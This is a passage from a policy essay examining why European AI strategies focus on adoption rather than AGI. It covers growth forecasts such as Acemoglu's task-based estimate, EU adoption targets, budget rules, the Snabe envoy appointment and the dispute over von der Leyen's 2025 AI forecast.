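In April 2026 France and Germany received a shared set of proposals for industrial AI, the *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026). The French embassy in Berlin had started the project in January 2025, and Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom, three research organisations, ran it. The report draws on workshops with more than 100 industry representatives and covers digital infrastructure, sovereignty and regulation, health, manufacturing, media, energy and farming.

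Some manufacturers still rely on spreadsheets and lack the structured data that AI needs. Experienced workers are retiring with knowledge that nobody has written down. In health, both countries pay hospitals largely for the treatments they carry out, so a program that keeps patients out of hospital can cost the hospital money. A better AI model would not fix that payment system, and Narayanan and Kapoor could use this example to show why diffusion takes time.

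The organisers are also sceptical of general-purpose models. They write that such models often deliver limited value in production because they lack a company's own data, and that in energy they fall short on precision and reliability. The objection about reliability may weaken, since reliability has improved as models have become more capable and may continue to improve. But even a more capable model will lack a company's private data unless the company shares it, which is why the report puts so much weight on trusted ways of sharing data.

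Fraunhofer calls the approach "field-driven" and says that industry's needs "directly shape roadmaps and future initiatives". This is a sensible way to find out why a machine-tool maker hasn't adopted AI, but a poor way to find out what happens if AI can do most of the work of the company's engineers, because each workshop starts from a sector's needs and takes the sector itself for granted. No workshop participant is responsible for the tax base or unemployment insurance. The report doesn't discuss AGI, and the additional foresight it recommends for farming is about climate change.

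Officials from both economics ministries accepted the report, and its sponsors want it to contribute to a large European industrial project on AI. If governments build their programmes this way, they can leave out AGI without anyone having decided that it is unlikely.

### Models in the national language

Elsewhere in the EU, governments mostly want models that work in their own languages. The Dutch government set out principles for safe and fair use in its January 2024 vision on generative AI, and is paying for GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model. Spain's May 2024 strategy includes ALIA, a family of public models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Denmark's December 2024 strategic approach to AI also supports Danish-language models. Poland's policy dates from December 2020, before ChatGPT, but its government has since backed PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models.

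| Country | Document | Main promise | Headline target or budget | Models the government supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI roadmap, May 2026 | AI as a source of industrial value | 10% of output AI-based by 2030 | Three European frontier labs by 2028; a leading model, system or tool by 2030 |
| France | National strategy, third phase, 2025 | France as an AI power | 80% of small and medium-sized firms using AI by 2030 | General-purpose models from French companies |
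| Netherlands | Vision on generative AI, January 2024 | Safe and fair use in line with public values | €13.5 million for GPT-NL | GPT-NL |
| Spain | AI Strategy, May 2024 | Wider use by firms and public offices | €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025 | ALIA |
| Denmark | Strategic approach to AI, December 2024 | Responsible use, especially in public services | Four initiatives, including a public-sector taskforce | Danish language models |
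| Poland | AI policy, December 2020 | AI for society, firms, science and the state | Goals in stages to 2027 and beyond | PLLuM |

AGI is not a prominent theme in any of the six strategies. The evidence is strongest for Germany and France, which have the most recent documents and together produce about two fifths of the EU's economic output. The Dutch and Spanish texts date from early 2024, so they are weaker evidence of what those governments expect now.

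A national language model is a modest aim by frontier standards. GPT-NL was built on a small budget to give Dutch users a lawful and transparent alternative for ordinary tasks. It would help little if the most capable foreign models became unavailable.

In 2021 the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet on long-term questions, classed AI as a "system technology" like the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The council argued that societies need decades to fit such technologies into their institutions, and that one of the government's first tasks is to dispel both exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears. This was a detailed case for the normal technology view, four years before Narayanan and Kapoor published theirs. It gave Dutch ministers an argument they could check against events, and it needs checking because the council made it before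 large language models had shown what they could do.

### Britain and other governments

The United Kingdom promotes adoption as keenly as any EU country. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 has 50 recommendations, many about data centres, skills and AI in public services. But the department that published it also houses the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study how people might lose control of AI. In 2023 the Government Office for Science also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and another in which very advanced systems arrive while their safety remains in doubt.

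France set up an institute for AI evaluation and security in 2025, but it mainly coordinates existing bodies. Smaller member states can reasonably leave the testing of frontier models to the EU's AI Office. Neither arrangement requires a finance or labour ministry to consider how such models would affect its own work, whereas the British scenarios at least give officials a starting point.

Governments outside Europe also emphasise AI adoption, in similar language. The Government of Canada's *Stratégie nationale d’intelligence artificielle du Canada* promises a stronger economy, well-paid jobs and a "responsible, safe and sovereign" AI industry, and says that AI should serve Canadians, not the other way round. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, a more aggressive adoption target than any in the table.

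Governments of very different kinds, in Europe and elsewhere, write about AI in terms of growth, jobs and sovereignty, probably because they already have ministries for these. They differ in how much else they do about AI. Britain has a smaller economy than Germany but has both an adoption plan and a serious effort to study frontier AI, so it is hard to argue that a large EU member state could not do the same.

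## How growth forecasts and adoption targets make AI look ordinary

The EU's AI strategies contain no growth forecasts, but central banks and finance ministries use them. Most of these forecasts put AI's contribution to European growth at well under one percentage point a year. They are low partly because economists usually start from the work people already do and estimate how much cheaper AI makes it. This method makes almost any technology look like an ordinary labour-saving tool.

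### The task-based estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out the best-known version in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as answering a customer or checking an invoice. To estimate the gain in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. This follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's weight in the economy. For example, a 10% cost saving in tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises total factor productivity by 0.5%.

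Acemoglu builds each of these two numbers from two others. One study of occupations suggested that AI could do or speed up tasks worth 19.9% of the US economy, and another suggested that using it would pay off in only 23% of suitable tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. Early experiments with AI assistants suggested a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier version of his paper used a slightly higher labour share and reached 0.71%, which some later studies still quote.

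In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the French government's AI commission, and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used. They arrived at 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. The last column below shows Acemoglu's estimate with only one of his inputs changed to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain over ten years |
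|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays off | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | about 53% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four changed together | | | 6.8% |

No single change does more than triple the result. The tenfold difference comes from multiplying several moderate disagreements.

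The second row has the strongest case for a higher number. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu keeps it constant for a decade, which assumes AI gets no cheaper in that time. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make AI worthwhile in about half of the suitable tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

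Aghion and Bunel's 60% figure is weaker. It comes from comparing AI's abilities with those that occupations require, and it measures a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to those tasks' share of economic output. On cost savings, they and Acemoglu mostly disagree about which experiments to average. Those experiments all date from 2023, when models were far weaker, and they measured workers using an AI assistant rather than AI agents working alone.

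Using the most cautious and most generous inputs they consider reasonable, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Even the top of that range is far below explosive growth, and so are the results from more extreme inputs. If AI affected every task, were profitable to use everywhere and did all the labour for free, their formula would give a gain of about 53% over ten years, or a little over 4% a year. Calculating the same cost saving exactly, without the formula's approximation for small changes, gives about 8% a year. By comparison, growth of 30% a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold over ten years.

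Acemoglu designed the formula for small changes, so this use goes well beyond its purpose. But for the same reason, a low result from it is not evidence against a large change.

### Estimates for Europe

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published the most detailed estimate for Europe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's method to 31 countries under 44 combinations of assumptions. Under the combination they find most plausible, AI raises productivity by about 1.1% over five years, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. They assume that AI is profitable in 18% of suitable tasks, a smaller share than in the United States, because lower European wages mean firms save less by replacing or speeding up labour. Luxembourg, with high wages and a large financial sector, gains about 2%, more than four times as much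 as Romania.

The five-year horizon is a judgement, since the formula doesn't include time. Misch and colleagues chose it partly because AI's capabilities and firms' use of it would probably change over a longer period, and partly to exclude the large transformational effects they think could arise after five years. They also note that AI could become cheap enough to pay off in about 80% of suitable tasks, which would make the gains around three and a half times as large.

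In the same study, Misch and colleagues also estimate how much regulation reduces this gain. They assume, for illustration, that licensing rules for professions, the AI Act and privacy law together halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply, and find that the gain shrinks by over 30%. Since the gain is 1.1% over five years, that is a reduction of less than 0.4 percentage points.

The newest estimate comes from Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB). He said on 4 December 2026 that if firms adopted AI broadly, productivity in the euro area would grow faster by 0.3 to 0.4 points a year for a decade, and by roughly half that if they were slower to adopt it, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026).

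Canepa reported for Reuters that in March the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, had said AI could raise productivity growth by more than 4 percentage points over the next decade, or by at least 1.5 if it spread at the pace of earlier innovations such as the internet. These are almost certainly totals for the whole ten years, which would make them about 0.4 and 0.15 points a year, close to what Vujčić said in December.

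In the speech, which the ECB (2026) published, Lane also reviewed other estimates, including one from the OECD and one by the economist Antonin Bergeaud, who used the task-based method for the euro area. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, instead extrapolates from recent investment in software and other intangible assets. His central estimate is about 0.3 points a year for Europe and as much as 1 point for the United States, according to the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

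| Estimate | Area | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 | AI gets no cheaper |
| Misch and colleagues | 31 European countries | About 0.2, for five years | AI pays off in 18% of suitable tasks |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | 0.29 | Acemoglu's method with some different inputs |
| Haskel | Europe | About 0.3 | Contribution follows recent investment trends |
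| ECB staff | Euro area | 0.3 to 0.4 | Broad adoption |
| OECD | Countries with high exposure to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 | Widespread adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel, by task | Mainly advanced economies | 0.68 | AI gets cheaper |
| Aghion and Bunel, by history | Europe and United States | 0.8 to 1.3 | AI resembles electricity or computers |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some refer to total factor productivity and others to labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The amounts are not trivial by European standards. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year, so even the ECB's figure would be a marked improvement.

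In their historical estimate, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will speed up productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s, and by about 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. The comparison is sensible, but the forecast assumes that AI is a normal technology, so it can't be used to test whether AI is one.

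*The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a briefing for the informal meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin in September 2026, repeats the IMF's estimate of about 1% over five years. It adds that longer-term estimates are typically larger and highly uncertain, but in the high-productivity scenario it cites, the world economy gains a little under 4% over ten years. The briefing also notes that AI could move income from labour to capital, which could affect tax collection. It gives no figure for that shift, so a minister could learn that the tax base is at risk without knowing what to budget for.

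### What the forecasts leave out

Misch and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for estimating large, longer-term effects such as new industries or faster scientific discovery. In their model, the economy has a fixed set of tasks, AI makes some of them cheaper, and everything else stays roughly the same.

The method therefore leaves out new tasks. An economist applying it to electricity in 1900 would have counted the savings from powering existing factories but missed the production line, which later brought the larger gains. Including new tasks might raise the growth forecast and, because they could employ displaced workers, make the outlook for jobs less alarming.

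Growth forecasts also leave out AI's effect on research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb from inventions like the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while it spread, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The microscope made further discoveries possible, so its effect on growth lasted longer. They regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

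Aghion and Bunel expect AI's effect on research to raise growth permanently, but leave it out of their estimates because its size is hard to quantify. They also caution that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but people still have to make and test them. Leaving the effect out, however, has the same result as setting it to zero. The omission was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now that AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, even if a proof is much further from industrial use than a new alloy is.

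Most importantly, the task-based formula leaves out the possibility that AI could replace human labour in general. In the formula, AI reduces the amount of labour that some tasks need, but people stay essential and their number limits what the economy can produce. That limit would disappear if companies could add workers by building more computers.

### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, examined this possibility in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Their argument begins with a standard textbook equation:

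Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is usually about one third. Doubling capital alone then raises output by only about 26%, because the same number of people operate twice as many machines. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. If the extra workers include researchers, A rises as well and output more than doubles.

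For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which made the economy grow further. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because a growing economy could build more chips to run them.

Suppose a computer costs €30,000 and does work worth €60,000 a year. If its owner spends half of that income on more computers, the number of computers doubles every year, ignoring the cost of electricity and repairs. No country can double its human workforce in a year. The doubling would eventually stop, because each new computer would add less once land, energy or some other input became scarce. The main dispute is over how soon that would happen.

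Epoch AI later built the feedback loop into a simulation called GATE (2025). The simulated economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and software. More computing power and better software allow AI to automate a larger share of tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. Acemoglu sets the share of tasks AI will affect in advance, whereas in GATE it depends on investment, so a forecast of high returns can help bring about the automation that produces them. GATE's results depend heavily on how much computing power full automation would need, which nobody knows.

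Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that it is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Physical bottlenecks and how strictly governments would regulate were among the questions they left open.

According to the bottleneck argument, the slowest essential step limits the whole process. Suppose machines take on 90% of all work, every worker moves to the remaining 10%, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output can then rise at most tenfold. If machines take on only half the work, output can at most double. The more work stays out of AI's reach, the stronger the objection is. A tenfold increase over a decade would still mean growth of about 26% a year.

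Energy is a more immediate problem in Europe. Data centres already use around 3% of its electricity, according to the Dublin briefing, and new grids and substations take years to build. At 30% growth, the economy could double before a European data centre got its permits. Supporters of the explosive growth argument can reply that AI would help to design and build power plants, and that investors would go where permits are quick. The energy objection is therefore more convincing for Europe than for the world as a whole.

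Governments could also forbid or slow automation, and voters might well demand it. A country that did so alone would fall behind others in wealth and military strength, so a lasting slowdown would probably need agreement among the main powers.

These are good reasons to doubt growth of 30% a year, but much weaker reasons to expect 0.3 points. Even with serious bottlenecks, scarce energy and a fair amount of regulation, growth could reach 5% or 8% a year, far above every estimate in the table.

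### The EU's target for 2030

The European Commission mostly looks to adoption for better growth. Its report *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2026) puts the EU's gap with the United States in output per hour at around 20%, and attributes it mainly to Europe's lag in producing and adopting digital technologies. Given that diagnosis, it makes sense to count how many firms have adopted these technologies.

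An EU decision of 14 December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, set a target for at least 75% of EU firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that runs its accounting software in the cloud can count towards this target even if it has never used AI.

The Commission tracks the target in two ways, by counting firms that use at least one of the three technologies and firms that use AI. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that 63.2% of firms used at least one of the technologies in 2025, exactly as planned. Almost 20% used AI, about half of the 39.1% that the Commission's ideal path required. Without further action, the Commission expects 54% of firms to use AI by 2030 and 75% no earlier than 2035.

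These projections also treat AI as an ordinary product. For the combined measure, the European Commission assumes the same speed of diffusion as for cloud computing. Its forecast for AI alone is close to a straight-line extension of the latest annual increase of 6.5 percentage points, which gives about 52% in 2030. If the share of firms using AI instead kept growing by 48% a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would pass 75% before the end of 2029. This growth has to slow as fewer firms are left to adopt AI, but nobody knows when.

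Finland is already well ahead of the EU-wide projection. In spring 2026, 55% of Finnish firms used AI, 17 points more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). At the other end, 5.2% of firms in Romania used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Finland is a small, rich and highly digital country, so its experience is a poor guide to Romania's, but it shows how quickly use can spread once it takes off.

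### What a yes-or-no count hides

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, gets these figures from a yearly survey of firms with ten or more employees, according to Inzonex's *Share of EU enterprises using AI*. The survey leaves out the very small businesses that make up most European firms. A firm counts as a user if it reports using at least one of several types of AI. On this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The AI Continent Action Plan cites the 2024 figure.

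An insurer with 200 employees counts as one firm that uses AI if a secretary uses it to transcribe meetings. Another insurer of the same size also counts as one if it has handed its whole claims department to AI agents and keeps two people to deal with complaints. If every European firm copied the first insurer, the EU would exceed its target with hardly any effect on the economy. But if a fifth of firms copied the second, millions of people might lose their jobs while the Commission reported that Europe was behind schedule.

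Firms' present use of AI is closer to the first insurer's. In 2025, 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse written language and 9.5% used it to generate images, video or audio, the two most common uses. The European Commission cites an OECD finding that manufacturers still use AI mostly for language and administrative tasks, and less in production itself.

The type of AI seems to matter for productivity. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that the link between AI use and labour productivity was strongest for image recognition and process automation. The recent rise in adoption, however, came mainly from text uses. The study shows only an association, so we can't tell from it whether AI made firms more productive or productive firms were quicker to buy it. But it gives a reason to doubt that each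 additional firm using AI adds the same amount to productivity, whatever it uses AI for.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether a survey counts workers or firms. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* cites a survey in which 41% of European workers said they used AI on the job in 2025, twice the share of firms that use AI according to Eurostat. Some employees may use chatbots without their managers' knowledge. Large firms are also more likely to adopt AI, and each counts only once in Eurostat's figure even though it employs many people.

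A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 came closer to measuring how much work AI has taken over. Among small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms, 42% used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps schedule, monitor or assign work). Most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). If that 2% rose to 20% within a couple of years, officials would have good reason to revisit their forecasts, even if the number of firms using AI had barely changed.

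## Why officials settle on adoption: powers, budgets, industry and distrust of AGI claims

Officials don't have to plan by the low growth forecasts and yes-or-no counts of AI users that make AI look ordinary. Four other pressures push European officials towards adoption: the limits of the EU's legal powers, the way it budgets, the kinds of company Europe has, and doubts about people who predict AGI. Officials have stated only some of these reasons, and the rest are inferred from laws, speeches and appointments.

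### Legal powers

The EU can act only where its member states have given it powers by treaty. Its broadest power is to replace differing national rules with common ones, so that goods and services can move freely in the single market. The AI Act rests mainly on this power, but the treaty article that grants it excludes taxation and the rights of employees. EU tax laws need the agreement of all 27 governments. The EU can fund research and support industry, but it cannot use its powers over industry to harmonise national laws. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

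The European Commission's AI strategies stay close to the limits of the EU's powers. The AI Continent Action Plan lists the strengths Europe should build on: a large single market with one set of safety rules, good research, start-ups and industrial know-how, and public supercomputers. The EU can pass laws or spend money in each of these areas. But AGI would also raise the questions of how to tax an economy with little wage income and how to support people without work, which are mostly the responsibility of national governments.

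Governments firmly guarded their own powers in the AI Act. As Csernatoni (2025) explains in *The EU's AI Power Play*, Article 2 exempts national-security uses of AI from the law. The European Parliament had wanted to ban most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but a coalition of member states led by France pushed for exceptions. Governments can now invoke national security to use AI for surveillance at protests or borders. The exemption also covers private companies that supply the technology.

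That dispute was about surveillance, so it doesn't show that Commission drafters kept AGI out of their strategies because they feared a similar fight, though some may have.

There are also good reasons to doubt that legal powers matter so much. A strategy is not a law, so the Commission needs no special power to describe what might happen. It wrote about military superiority in Apply AI even though defence is largely a national matter. The EU also used its single-market power to regulate the most capable general-purpose models, so that power covers more than one might expect. National governments control taxes, benefits and security, yet most of them, including Germany's and Denmark's, have left AGI out of their strategies too. The limits on EU powers explain why the Commission offers computing centres and advice for small firms, but they do not explain well why it leaves out AGI.

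### A budget fixed years ahead

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. The Commission proposes a budget, which takes effect only if every national government approves it and the European Parliament consents. The current budget of about €1.2 trillion runs from 2021 to 2027, and negotiators settled most of it in 2019 and 2020.

On 20 May 2025, Commission President von der Leyen complained in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that 90% of the EU budget had a fixed purpose from the start and that less than 4% was flexible. Of a €1.2 trillion budget over seven years, 4% is €48 billion, or just under €7 billion a year. That is about 0.04% of the EU's economic output to cover every kind of surprise, from floods to war.

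She added that investments take years to carry out, so the EU ends up funding priorities from several years ago. This delay does less harm to a plan for cancer-screening software, which still helps a hospital if it arrives three years late, than to a plan for workers who suddenly lose their jobs and can't wait that long for help.

Von der Leyen wants the next EU budget to pay out money in instalments as recipients meet agreed objectives. This suits adoption better than contingency planning, because an auditor can check how many firms have used a grant to install AI, while a good emergency plan may never be used. Governments also like programmes that benefit them visibly, and a small central team preparing for an AI emergency would give most of them nothing to show their voters. According to the European Commission, the first 13 AI Factories involve 17 member states, which presumably made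 that programme easier to agree on.

The budget therefore plausibly favours adoption, but cost can hardly have been the main obstacle to a plan for AGI, because planning is cheap. The Commission estimates that GPT@EC, its generative AI project, will cost about €7 million over three years, as Shrishak and Birhane report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). A small group of economists could study how AGI would affect tax revenue and unemployment for less.

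Officials may also trust themselves to improvise. In the same speech, von der Leyen recalled how the EU had borrowed for its member states during the pandemic and turned a safety margin in the budget into an emergency tool. EU leaders agreed on the pandemic recovery fund within months, which was very fast for the EU, but the main payments began only in the summer of 2021, about a year later. That wait would be harder for people who had permanently lost their jobs to AI than for people who expected their old jobs to come back.

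The Commission has proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* describes it as "more flexible", with national contributions staying constant. Flexible money is most useful when someone has already planned how to spend it. Euronews (2025) reported that repaying the pandemic debt will take an estimated €24 billion a year, which is about 8% of the total and more than twice the share that has been flexible until now.

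Most national governments pass a budget every year, so the seven-year cycle can't explain why their AI strategies look so similar to the EU's.

### The race Europe thinks it can win

Officials speak much more openly about Europe's industrial position. Csernatoni gives figures, many from Draghi's 2024 report, that show how far behind Europe was in developing AI. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models, the large models that other AI products are built on, had come from the United States, 15% from China and 12% from the rest of the world. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider held 2%.

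Europe is much stronger in the industries that would use AI, such as cars and pharmaceuticals. It has also had a lead in advanced robotics, though Csernatoni warns it may lose this. A politician could reasonably conclude from this that Europe should compete on using AI.

Snabe made this case to all 27 commissioners at a private seminar on 4 September 2026. He told them that lifting Europe's slow productivity with AI mattered more than racing to build the best models, according to *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico. A week earlier, one of the Commission's AI experts had given a similar briefing to the commissioners' heads of cabinet, who run their private offices. According to the slides, the United States and China might lead on models and computing power, but Europe could still gain by putting AI to use. The examples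 included digital advice for farmers, simpler rules for trying out self-driving cars, and secure ways to share the data that personalised medicine needs.

Twelve days after the seminar, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe didn't need to build frontier AI to get the most value from it. She may already have thought so, but this is still unusually direct evidence of why officials favour adoption, because the advisers gave Europe's position in the race as a reason to concentrate on adoption and she then made a similar argument in public.

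Other statements suggest the Commission came to AI with an economic problem in mind. In August, von der Leyen urged businesses to make major advances in AI to make up for Europe's loss of economic power, according to The National (2026). She said cheap imported energy, open global trade, growing access to the Chinese market and American protection had "all disappeared". Someone who sees AI as a remedy for these losses will naturally ask what it can do for Europe's existing companies.

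Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, compared AI to the internet. Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis warns that EU must “catch up” on artificial intelligence* reports that he acknowledged the EU had not fully reaped the internet's productivity gains and said it must not repeat the same mistakes. This is an excellent reason to hurry if AI resembles the internet, but it does little to show whether AI does. Dombrovskis himself expected AI to power advanced weapons as well as raise productivity.

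Europe's weakness in frontier models may be a good reason not to bet on building them, but it doesn't justify neglecting what they might do. Relying on other countries' models makes planning more necessary, just as a country that imports all its oil needs a plan for an oil crisis more than one with its own wells does.

In June 2026, US authorities forced the American company Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national-security concerns, showing European users that their supply of AI was not secure either. Hürriyet Daily News reports that von der Leyen responded at a G7 meeting in Evian, France, by calling for a strong partnership so that citizens and companies on both sides could "safely use the best AI models". Europe therefore needs the continued cooperation of foreign suppliers and their governments to win a race to adopt AI.

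### An envoy from Siemens

The Commission had appointed Snabe on 3 June 2026. He used to run the German software company SAP and now chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which makes industrial equipment and software. His background suggests that the Commission wanted advice from someone with industry experience. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his brief covers data centres, chips, large language models and the use of AI across industrial sectors. In that press release, the Commission justified the appointment partly by saying that his expertise was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission".

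Critics objected at once. Siemens had lobbied for looser AI rules, and in May the Council and the Parliament had agreed to move much of the AI in machinery from the AI Act to separate machinery rules (The Next Web, *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*). Germany had led the push for that exemption. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch lawmaker who led the Greens' work on AI in the Parliament, complained that the company had fought AI rules and would now "get to decide how we are going to integrate AI" (Haeck, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, 2026).

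Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and its full assessment of possible conflicts. They argued that the interests of one established company differ from those of small firms, workers and consumers (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

Four campaign groups went further and demanded that von der Leyen revoke the appointment. One of them, The Good Lobby (2026), set out the case:

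- Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.
- Snabe still owned more than $4 million of stock in C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses.
- He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres.
- He was also on the board of Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba.

The Commission replied that it had assessed Snabe's interests before appointing him and found no conflict. He would hold the unpaid post until 31 March 2027 and suspend his roles at C3.ai and Google Cloud until then. He could stay at Siemens but would attend fewer board meetings, Cuomo (2026) reports. A spokesperson mentioned "specific safeguards" for Snabe's possible return to industry but gave no details when asked about conflicts of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put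 “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

Another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was fully behind the AI Act and that Snabe was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. This explains why the Commission wanted an industrialist but doesn't address the complaint about his shares. Without the assessment, outsiders can't tell how the Commission weighed his shares.

The Commission has had similar trouble before. Bertuzzi recalls that in 2024 von der Leyen had to withdraw the appointment of Markus Pieper, a member of her party, as envoy for small businesses. In 2015 the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber.

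But Snabe can't have caused the Commission's focus on adoption, since the Commission published Apply AI eight months before appointing him. He could still reinforce that focus, particularly if the Commission lacks the expertise to challenge him. His financial interests don't all favour a modest view of AI. A company that sells power to data centres would do very well if the world rushed to build AGI. Siemens probably has more to gain from a policy of putting AI into factories, but Snabe also knows factories well, so his advice may reflect his career as much as his shareholdings.

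His November blueprint continues in the same direction. According to The News International, its goal is to close the EU's competitiveness gap through faster adoption of industrial AI by 2030.

### The forecast of May 2025

Distrust of AGI claims is easier to find among the Commission's critics than in the Commission itself. The main dispute began with the same budget speech in which von der Leyen complained about inflexible spending. She cited AI as an example of something the budget's designers had failed to foresee. When they negotiated the budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and she added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

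She did not discuss what this would mean for jobs or security. She went on to say that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, then turned to storms, flooding and heatwaves. She used the forecast to argue for keeping more money in reserve.

Von der Leyen had been more careful in February. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, instead of saying "we", as she did in May.

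The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out the basis for this. The Commission eventually supplied its sources, as Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025). They were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. All three run companies that profit when governments and investors expect rapid progress.

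On 10 November 2025, ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), the letter had 73 signatories from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America. A week later, it had more than 200. The signatories worked in fields from computer science and cognitive science to ethics and sociology.

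The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate". The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes their description of the forecast's sources as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They feared that the president was damaging Europe's reputation for reliable science and feeding a speculative bubble. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also wanted the Commission to examine such claims rigorously in future and obtain independent scientific advice.

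A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

The first part of this answer is defensible if read literally, because AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it. But von der Leyen had said "we expect", and few listeners would have taken that as a remark about errors in old forecasts. The second part is a good principle, but the Commission had published Apply AI only a month earlier without any plan for what to do if AGI arrived.

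### A bad source can still be right

The letter made two objections that need separate answers: that the president had relied on interested parties, and that the forecast was wrong, or at least unsupported by data.

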